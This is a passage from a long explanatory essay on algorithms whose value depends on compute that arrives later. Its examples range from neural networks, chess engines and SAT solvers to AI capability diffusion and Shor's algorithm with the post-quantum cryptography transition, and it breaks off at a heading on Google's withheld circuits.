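The modern training methods cut the errors by about 60%. A different formula for measuring error and a newer rule for adjusting the weights reduced the count from 82 to 72. Shifting the images slightly during training reduced it to 43, and adding dropout and AlexNet's activation function reduced it to 32. Training took almost four times as long with these changes, so on the 1989 workstation it would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. LeCun's group could have waited that long, so on this small task the network was limited more by missing ideas than by hardware.

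Faster hardware improves accuracy by letting researchers train larger networks on more data, and Karpathy soon needed to do so. He expected any large further gain to require a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer than anyone could have used for the purpose in 1989. Several later inventions would not have helped him at this size, since they mainly keep very large networks stable during training. He also built a transformer about the size of the 1989 network, and it did worse than the convolutional design. That was one informal trial, but it fits the evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

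### Mixture-of-experts models and Gallager's codes

The mixture-of-experts design changed more between its invention and its later success. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published it in 1991. Several small networks, the experts, each learned part of a task, while another network learned how much to rely on each of them. The inventors wanted to stop the parts of a task from interfering with one another during training, and they tested the design on telling vowel sounds apart. Every expert processed every input, so the design did not save compute on each example.

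The version of mixture of experts that matters for language models appeared in 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google added a router that runs only a few experts for each piece of text. A model could then have far more weights without a matching rise in the compute needed for each word. Their largest model had 137 billion weights. This approach needed many connected chips to hold the experts and new methods for spreading work evenly among them. Many leading language models now use the design. The 1991 inventors were interested in specialisation rather than size, and nothing in their experiments suggested this use.

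Gallager's codes come from communications engineering rather than AI. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. Robert Gallager described low-density parity-check codes in his doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960 and published them soon afterwards. In these codes, each check covers only a few bits of the message. The receiver guesses every bit, compares the guesses with the checks, and keeps revising them until they satisfy the checks. The codes work best on long messages, which need many of these small calculations.

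Robert Gallager's low-density parity-check codes are decoded by repeated guessing, which took more computation than affordable receivers of the 1960s could do, and engineers largely ignored the codes for three decades. In 1993, turbo codes, a different family that is also decoded by repeated guessing, revived interest in such methods. David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes in the mid-1990s and showed that they came very close to the theoretical limit on reliable communication over a noisy channel. Wi-Fi, satellite television and 5G phone networks now use codes of this type.

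Gallager designed his codes for communication, so he foresaw their purpose, but he could hardly have known how long it would be before they were used. His case is the closest one here to an old algorithm that needed only better hardware, although later researchers improved the pattern of checks.

### Chess programs on old and new computers

Running new programs on old hardware, and old programs on new hardware, separates the contributions of software and hardware more directly. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well a modern chess program would play on computers from the 1990s. The benchmark was IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer, which had 480 specialised chess chips and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

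Hippke had Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, play about 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. He imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions it could examine. This gave a playing strength for each level of compute, which he matched to real machines using old speed tests. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 personal computer from 1994 managed about 70 million. With modern software, a desktop computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him.

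Modern software's advantage over the older programs was equivalent to having at most 100 to 1,000 times more compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. Hippke did not run the program on a real 486, and his simulations gave it a constant amount of memory, which may be unrealistic for very old machines. The dates could also be off by up to two years. When he repeated the experiment in 2021, the numbers differed but the pattern was similar.

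Chess is a case of hardware overhang rather than a latent hazard, but the newer software's advantage shrank on the slowest machines. Chess engines that use neural networks also lost more strength on slow computers than conventional engines did. Both results raise the question of whether newer chess programs are simply better or were designed for bigger computers.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano addressed this question in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He separated progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To measure the last of these, he proposed two matches between an old program and a new one:

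1. Run the old program on its own hardware, and find how little compute the new one needs to beat it.
2. Run the new program on its own hardware, and find how much compute the old one needs to beat it.

The first match estimates the compute-equivalent gain on old computers, and the second estimates it on new ones. If the second gain is much larger, a good part of the progress came from adapting to more compute. Christiano also warned that modern engines contain chess knowledge that their developers obtained with large computers. This knowledge gives the engines an advantage on old hardware that a 1990s programmer could not have produced.

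In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke matched a 1990s chess program against modern Stockfish. The older program lost all 1,000 games, so he could not measure the gap in strength. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish in fast games and found that the older version needed about 32 times as much compute to keep up. Good personal computers had become about eight times faster in that period. Giving the older version eight times as much compute closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. By this measure, software explains at least half of the improvement.

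These experiments don't show how much of the software progress was adaptation, because nobody measured the same pair of programs at both levels of compute. Hippke's curves suggest that the answer depends on the standard of play. One estimate based on them is that modern software would have cut the compute needed to win the 1995 computer chess championship by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. Software looks much more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly play that well at any speed.

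Other tasks may behave differently. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that a modern Go program running on one processor core, with hardly any search, can play better than older programs on large clusters. The reader credited this mainly to new hardware, which had made it practical to train neural networks. Another reader objected that chess is unusual because its software improved slowly and steadily for decades, whereas a single paper has transformed some other problems. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in several fields, including chess and Go, to computing power. Software may therefore have mattered about as much as hardware for some problems and little for others.

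### The Time Leap Challenge

The clearest experiment of this kind concerns logic solvers. These programs take a long logical formula and look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies it. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three new ones on real computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average, they solved the following numbers:

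| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new computer, although each group solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has mattered at least as much as progress in hardware for these problems.

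Their figures also suggest that the newer algorithms made better use of the newer hardware. Moving to the 2019 computer let the old solvers finish an average of 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. The true difference may be larger, because the new solvers had few problems left to solve. The winner of a 2019 solver competition performed best of all the solvers on the new computer but worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines.

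The researchers chose problems that the old solvers had some chance of finishing, and they caution that other problems or solvers might give different results. They also counted solved problems rather than measuring how much compute the old solvers would have needed to catch up, so their table can't give a compute-equivalent gain. It is still good evidence that an algorithm's value can depend on the machine running it.

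### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out for decades because they didn't suit the available hardware and software, then succeeded when these changed. Until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, which apply hand-written rules to stored knowledge. Hooker argues that these methods stayed popular partly because they suited the programming languages and computers of the period.

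How well an algorithm fits a chip can matter as much as the chip's speed. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. A forecast based on CPU progress alone would have missed most of this change. To predict when a method might become dangerous, an author therefore has to consider which kinds of hardware people will build, as well as how much.

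Specialised chips can also keep a method weak. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on the chips that companies had optimised for ordinary neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that hardware built for transformers may hold back other kinds of language model, such as text diffusion models. If so, growth in compute will most help methods that resemble current ones, and an unusual method may stay harmless until somebody builds a chip for it.

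Hooker admits that her claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe how a failed idea would have done on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have disappointed on any chip. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, nevertheless responds to the hardware lottery by recommending that researchers anticipate new hardware and develop algorithms for it before it is widely available. This is ordinary scientific advice, but researchers who follow it would deliberately publish methods that gain most of their value once the hardware spreads.

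### How far these cases generalise

People remember neural networks and Gallager's codes because both succeeded. There is no comparable record of algorithms that stayed weak even when run with far more compute, so these examples cannot show how often an old algorithm becomes powerful.

Logic solvers benefited unevenly from 20 years of hardware progress. Between the 1999 and 2019 computers, one solver from 2003 improved from 37 solved problems to 93, but Grasp, from 1996, improved only from 73 to 76, and Satz, from 1998, from 7 to 9. Fichte and colleagues tested too few programs to reliably estimate how often old algorithms become powerful on newer hardware, but their results are a warning against assuming that any old algorithm will do so on a fast enough machine.

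Even specialists have been wrong about which methods would benefit from new hardware. Raina and colleagues expected graphics chips to transform learning from unlabelled data, and the chips made their deep belief networks much faster to train. But three years later, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition using labelled data alone. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who built AlexNet, still expected that training first on unlabelled data would help, but vision researchers mostly stopped using deep belief networks and other methods that did this layer by layer. Learning from unlabelled data became central again with language models, but through different algorithms.

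The delays in these cases were also long: 23 years from LeCun's network to AlexNet, 26 years from the first mixture-of-experts model to Shazeer's, and more than 30 years for Gallager's codes. Withholding backpropagation in the 1960s would probably have achieved little, since other researchers reinvented it long before suitable hardware existed. Future delays may be shorter. If the compute behind leading AI models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase 3,000-fold in about five years. A similar increase, from a 1989 workstation to Karpathy's laptop, took 33 years. The comparison is loose because the faster growth comes partly from rising spending by a few companies, while the laptop is a cheap machine that anyone can buy.

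Most of the revived methods also needed ideas that their inventors did not have. AlexNet combined backpropagation and convolution with a new activation function, dropout and a huge labelled dataset. Mixture-of-experts models needed a new kind of router. An author judging whether an algorithm could later become dangerous would have to predict these contributions as well as the growth of compute. Responsibility is spread over many publications, and some of the necessary contributions, such as a simpler activation function, would have looked too minor to withhold.

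## When does the needed compute arrive, and who gets it first?

Enough compute to use a published method may arrive within a few years, after many decades, or never. The timing depends on how much compute the method needs, how much a particular actor can afford, and how quickly that amount grows. A large AI company may therefore be able to use a method long before a small group can.

### Calculating the wait

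Let N be the compute that a method needs and A the compute that an actor can afford today. If the actor's reach grows by a factor of g every year, it will be A·g^t after t years. Setting this equal to N and solving for t gives the waiting time in years:

t = ln(N/A) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The growth factor g combines how much more calculation a dollar buys each year, how much algorithmic improvements reduce the calculation needed for the same result, and how fast the actor's own budget grows.

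Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and an actor has a fixed budget of $1 million, so the cost must fall by a factor of 1,000 before the actor can afford it. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and nothing else changes, that takes about 20 years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year and the wait is about 5 years. If they cut it by a factor of only 1.3, the cost falls by a factor of 1.82 each year and the wait is about 11.5 years.

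The growth rate matters much more than the size of the gap. If the run cost $10 billion, the 5-year wait would be only about a year and a half longer.

One of the best-known AI forecasts went wrong because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Later data suggested 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and rounded its rate down. In 2023 another researcher updated her model and got a median date of 2043 for human-level AI. With the newer growth rates, the same model gives 2030.

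### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. At that rate, the wait in the example would be about 17 years if only hardware improved, or between 14 and 22 years across the 90% confidence interval. Epoch AI found that growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures are based on the chips' rated peak performance and purchase price, but a small actor would probably rent them.

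Estimates for algorithms vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which includes gains from better data and from training after the first stage. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest figure. Combining each rate with the growth of 1.49 in hardware produces these waits for a 1,000-fold gap:

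| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Basis for the rate | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| none | hardware alone | 17 |
| 1.3 | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 10 |
| 2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 6.3 |
| 6 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 3.2 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 2.6 |
| 60 | MIRI | 1.5 |

The shortest waits in the table probably don't apply to a method that nobody has yet used at scale. MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A developer who is catching up can often train a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation). Ho describes an early case in which the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The first developer to reach a capability has no such model to learn from. But distillation can't fully explain the fall in compute, because some studies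 that tried to exclude it still found very fast progress.

The estimates are also statistically weak. Across the studies Ho collected, the error bars run from 1.1x to 300x a year. A critic has argued that one of Ho's own papers may overstate the growth rate by up to a factor of 9. A small actor may also gain less than the average from new algorithms, since some help little at low compute.

Leading developers progress faster because their budgets grow too. The cost of training the largest language models rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, and their compute by a factor of 5. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, by lasting longer or using a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

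### From unlimited compute to a few years

Some methods exist only on paper because they assume unlimited compute. Leike and Hutter point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that infinite computation would make chess trivial, since a program could work through every possible game. Marcus Hutter had proposed a similar ideal for general intelligence, called AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). An AIXI agent considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

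No computer can run AIXI exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that no program is certain to settle on AIXI's choices, however long it runs, though they did find such a program for a version that falls slightly short of the best possible reward. Hutter's original paper also outlines a version that considers only programs within a fixed length of *l* bits and a fixed running time. Each decision takes 2^*l* times that running time. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, the multiplier is roughly 10³⁰¹. Computing power would have to grow fivefold every year for more than 400 years to make up that factor, and the world would run out of material for chips long before then.

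Publishing AIXI therefore did not create the usual latent hazard, because the compute it needs will never arrive. It could still contribute to one by inspiring other algorithms. Leike and Hutter mention that it inspired some impressive applications, but these are separate algorithms with their own compute requirements.

Rerunning evolution is possible in principle. Cotra's forecast included an estimate of the computation that animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each calculating as fast as a nematode worm, which gave a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave this estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's median, from the energy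 that the Earth receives from the Sun and the rate at which bodies turn energy into computation. They also hoped to estimate the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, but made little progress.

The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and 10⁴¹ FLOP is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much. Training compute would reach that level in about 20 years if it grew fivefold a year, but at current rates the cost of a training run would rise by a factor of more than 100 billion. If spending stayed constant and chips improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, it would take more than 80 years. Cotra herself expected chip prices to level off after falling by a factor of a million, and she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. Under those limits, cheaper chips and bigger budgets together would still fall several orders of magnitude short.

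Publishing this estimate doesn't seem to have created any hazard. People have long known that evolution produced intelligence, and a compute figure doesn't tell anyone how to build the simulation. A developer rich enough to try it would have found cheaper routes much earlier.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, considered a smaller leap ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude). He imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that projects which used 10²³ FLOP in reality could use 10³⁵. He then asked what people could build by the end of 2020 with the ideas of the time, and suggested five projects:

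- a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on about 30,000 video games and the text of the internet
- a language model with 10¹⁷ weights, whose copies divide large tasks among themselves
- a virtual world in which creatures evolve under strong selection for intelligence
- engineering software that tests huge numbers of designs in very detailed simulations
- simulated brains, adjusted over many generations until they learn something

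The virtual world would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution to fit the budget. Kokotajlo thought this might be feasible if it started with large-brained land animals and rewarded reasoning directly. He gave a 90% chance that such a leap in compute would produce AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, while Cotra's forecast implied about 50%. Both figures are judgements, and he warned that as a non-specialist he had probably overestimated some of the projects. A reader of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* added that people who ask how much compute an imagined technology needs tend to assume the technology would be a sensible use of that compute, though there may be easier ways to get the same result.

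If training compute grew fivefold each year, the largest training runs would reach 10³⁵ FLOP about 12 years after the largest known one. If spending stayed constant, reaching that level would take nearly 50 years. Better algorithms would shorten either wait, since a developer would need less than 10³⁵ FLOP to get the same result.

If Kokotajlo is right, many of the methods public in 2020 were latent hazards, because the projects he describes require engineering but no new ideas. But withholding any one method would probably have achieved little, because he expected several unrelated projects to succeed, and a developer who lacked the method for one could have pursued another.

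The transformer shows how short the wait can be. In scaling experiments, its efficiency advantage over the older LSTM design grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is 30 times as much compute. Leading developers now increase their compute by that factor in just over two years. Withholding a method is most likely to help when the wait is this short, because others have less time to find it first.

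### The access effect and the performance effect

The waiting-time formula treats each actor separately. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown consider how the same progress affects rich and poor actors together. Their model has two steps. Hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn those operations into a level of performance:

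p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance achievable on a given budget (the performance effect). The access effect can be large. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will mostly appear first at the largest developers, then spread to medium-sized companies and eventually to individuals. By then the largest developers will have much better models and may have encountered other dangerous abilities.

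*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates recent yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. At these rates, better hardware and algorithms would let an actor with a fixed budget of $1 million match today's $1 billion training run in about 4.6 years. If the leading developer's spending keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it will by then be spending about $67 billion on a run. The smaller actor will have the capability that originally caused concern, but the leading developer will be spending 67,000 times as much, up from 1,000 times today.

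The years between the leader's discovery and the wider spread give time to prepare. The leader can test its model, warn others and use its better systems for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This only works if the leader notices the danger, and some abilities may become apparent only after release. A better model may also offer little defence against harm done with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that is very good at predicting protein structures but still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse model.

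A lead also shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends more on improving them gains almost nothing while everyone else catches up. Some harmful tasks may also have a ceiling. For example, once a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, a better model may add little.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same algorithms, and that people can only use models they trained themselves. Dropping the first two assumptions mostly favors the leaders, who have increased their spending fastest. An extended version of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that they also increasingly keep their best methods private, so those methods spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent discovery.

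Relaxing the third assumption helps everybody else. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. If the developer releases the weights or someone steals them, a small actor no longer has to wait for affordable training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year. Paying a company to run a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The time until an actor can afford to train a model from scratch is therefore the longest it would have to wait for the ability.

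### Methods that favour the largest developers

A scale-dependent method widens the gap between large and small actors as soon as both adopt it. In the earlier invented example, the new method's advantage grew with the fourth root of the compute that the old method used. An actor using the new method with 10²⁰ FLOP would get the same results as one using the old method with about 22 times as much compute. For a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP, the multiple would be about 2,200. Measured by the compute the old method would need to match them, the gap between the two would grow from a factor of one million to a factor of 100 million.

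The early danger from publishing such a method would therefore come mainly from companies and states that can already afford huge training runs. They are more likely to cause harm through loss of control, a faster AI race or deliberate use by a government than through ordinary crime. A small criminal group might gain nothing from the paper for years, and could make its models worse by following it. Withholding the method from the public does little to reduce the early danger if the developer that discovers it is also the one most likely to mishandle it, although it could still slow that developer's rivals.

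*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to their training compute. Better techniques matter most below the frontier, so a small actor can benefit greatly from them, but mostly by reaching levels that larger actors have already passed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead developers to find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Publishing those algorithms would help actors with small budgets almost immediately.

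### Harmful uses that need little compute

Some harmful uses already need very little compute. *Small models, big threats*, a RAND study (Puri, 2026), estimated the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, and found that nearly all of them fitted on consumer hardware. Puri based the size of each campaign on real cases, broke it into pieces of text, sound and pictures, and measured the compute each piece took on an older chip. The study also collected scores for over 5,000 openly available language models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year.

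The study measured the cost of producing the material but did not test whether it would deceive anyone. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small (under 30 billion weights) are good enough to carry out all the campaigns. He also warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on benchmarks. Still, he cites experiments in which people recognised faces or voices faked by small models only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

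The compute for these uses is already available, so they are not latent hazards. Specialised scientific models may also need relatively little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

Rules based on compute thresholds are a poor defence against harms of this kind. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the models in Puri's campaigns fall below that. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much of science and business. Every ordinary task Puri measured, including predicting protein structures, transcribing phone calls and training recommendation systems, needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns.

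Compute thresholds are better suited to methods that are dangerous only in very large training runs. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is still concentrated in relatively few large data centres, where governments could monitor it. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Regulators would have to lower it tenfold about every two years if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or about every seven months if it falls 60-fold a year. Scale-dependent progress would weaken a threshold more slowly, because most of the benefit goes to training runs above the limit. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so his plan for restraining AI restricts some research as well as large training runs.

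## What has happened with code-breaking algorithms published before the quantum computers to run them?

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would break most of the public-key cryptography protecting the internet, if anyone had a large enough quantum computer. Nobody has built one yet. Cryptographers have used the time to develop replacements, and governments want their most important systems to switch by about 2030. Researchers have also greatly reduced the size of the quantum computer the attack would need. Google withheld its latest improvement of this kind in 2026, and an outside researcher published an equivalent about two months later.

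### What Shor's algorithm does

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open network. It also lets a software company sign an update so that a phone can check where the update came from. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key. Calculating the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse has to be practically impossible. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who could factor that product could work out the private key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a secret number, and the public key is the result of adding a known point on a curve to itself that many times.

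Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, the sequence can be the remainders when the powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) are divided by 15. These remainders are 1, 2, 4 and 8, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2 to the power of two is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

For the 617-digit numbers in common RSA keys, the sequence can run for more than 10⁶⁰⁰ steps before repeating, far too many for an ordinary computer to list. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, a combination of many states at once. Reading its memory returns only one of them, so Shor designed the calculation so that unhelpful results cancel out, leaving one that reveals the length of the repeat. A similar procedure finds the secret number in elliptic-curve cryptography.

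In 2001, researchers at IBM and Stanford used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 on a machine with seven qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Larger attacks are difficult mainly because qubits are error-prone. Even on good hardware, about one in a thousand operations fails, while an attack on a real key takes tens of millions of consecutive operations. Engineers therefore plan to combine hundreds of physical qubits into each error-corrected, or logical, qubit. The algorithm is an extreme case of scale dependence, because a machine that is too small can attack only short keys that nobody relies on.

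### The move to replacement cryptography

After Shor's paper, cryptographers knew they needed public-key systems based on problems that his algorithm can't solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for such systems in 2016 and released its first three standards in August 2024, 30 years after the algorithm appeared. One standard is for establishing shared keys, and the other two are for digital signatures.

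*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for phasing out quantum-vulnerable cryptography. NIST will deprecate it after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, sets earlier deadlines for important federal systems, which must use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

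Other post-quantum deadlines are similar. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists 2030 for Australia and 2031 to 2035 for Canada. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare are aiming for 2029.

Many organisations are not ready despite the long notice. NIST estimates that replacing the old algorithms everywhere could take 10 to 20 years. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully addressed the three preparatory practices it checked, and some lacked a complete inventory of their systems. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) summarises a survey of available products, which found that suppliers are already shipping the new key-establishment algorithms but that support for the new signature algorithms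 lags behind.

The replacements could also turn out to be weak. In 2022 two researchers broke the smallest version of SIKE, a system NIST was still considering in its competition, in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. NIST therefore allows hybrid systems, which combine an old algorithm with a new one but are more complex and need more computation. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster, ahead of a deadline on 1 January. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat but that researchers expect attacks to improve. On this view, being able to swap algorithms quickly matters more than confidence in any one of them.

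### Traffic stored now and read later

One harm begins before anyone has a suitable quantum computer. A spy agency can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it when one becomes available. The White House order cites this risk as a reason for acting now.

Suppose an organisation needs *m* years to replace the system it uses to establish encryption keys, and its messages must stay secret for *s* years. The last messages it sends under the old system must stay secret until *m* + *s* years from now. If a code-breaking machine arrives sooner, anyone who stored those messages can read them while they still need to be secret. A hospital that needs 10 years to switch and must keep medical records private for 15 years is therefore at risk if the machine arrives within 25 years.

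Replacing the old encryption later can't protect traffic that somebody has already copied. NIST therefore advises agencies to start with key establishment for data that is especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time. Signatures are usually less urgent, since a forger needs a working quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures.

The earlier calculation of how much danger publication adds starts from when the necessary compute arrives, but an attacker can start collecting encrypted traffic much earlier. Withholding an improved version of the attack would do little to prevent this, because anyone who expects a quantum computer eventually already has a reason to store traffic.

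### Better machines and cheaper attacks

Quantum computers have improved since the seven-qubit experiment of 2001, but they remain far too small to break the encryption keys in use. Google's Willow chip, announced in 2024, had 105 qubits. Google's engineers showed that errors in a logical qubit became rarer as they used more physical qubits to protect it, which is essential for long calculations.

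The estimated size of the quantum computer needed has fallen at the same time. In 2021 Gidney and Ekerå calculated that breaking a common RSA key could take 20 million physical qubits, and by 2025 Gidney had reduced the figure to one million. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) attributes a factor of about four in this reduction to better algorithms and the rest to better ways of running them on physical hardware.

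Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, so a smaller quantum computer can break them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough. Litinski had estimated about 9 million in 2023, although for a different kind of hardware.

Estimates in logical qubits are easier to compare because they don't depend on the hardware. Toffoli gates account for most of the computing resources an attack needs, and their number largely determines how long it takes.

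| Estimate for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Litinski, 2023 | over 2,200 | 200 million |
| Chevignard and colleagues, 2026 | 1,100 | over 100 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026, fewest qubits | up to 1,200 | up to 90 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026, fewest gates | up to 1,450 | up to 70 million |
| Schrottenloher, June 2026, fewest qubits | 1,208 | 73 million |
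| Schrottenloher, June 2026, fewest gates | 1,462 | 58 million |

With the March 2026 figures, a fast quantum computer would need about 20 minutes to find a private key. It could do half the work before receiving the public key, leaving 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one before it is recorded.

Better machines and attacks that need fewer qubits both shorten the wait. As an invented example, suppose the best machine has 1,000 suitable qubits and the attack needs 500,000. If machines double in size every year and the attack still needs 500,000, the wait is about nine years. If the requirement also halves every year, the wait is about four and a half years. Much of the danger from Shor's 1994 paper therefore depends on improvements that other people published later. Babbush and colleagues note that estimates of the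 qubits needed can't fall indefinitely, but they think attacks on elliptic curves may have more room for improvement than attacks on RSA, which researchers have studied more.

A design that needs fewer qubits is not necessarily more practical. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of only 10,000 physical qubits for a neutral-atom machine, which would run much more slowly than a superconducting one. Babbush and colleagues think a flat grid of half a million qubits is probably more feasible than some smaller designs, because those need long-range connections that nobody has yet demonstrated in superconducting devices.

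Forecasts of when code-breaking quantum computers will arrive vary widely. One group cited by Long and colleagues expects a machine able to break elliptic-curve keys between 2027 and 2033, given certain assumptions about hardware. Craig Gidney, who designed Google's improved circuits, puts the chance of such a machine "within years" at more than 10% but not more than 50% in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). EconoTimes mentions cryptographer Adam Back's forecast of 20 to 40 years.

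### Google's withheld circuits

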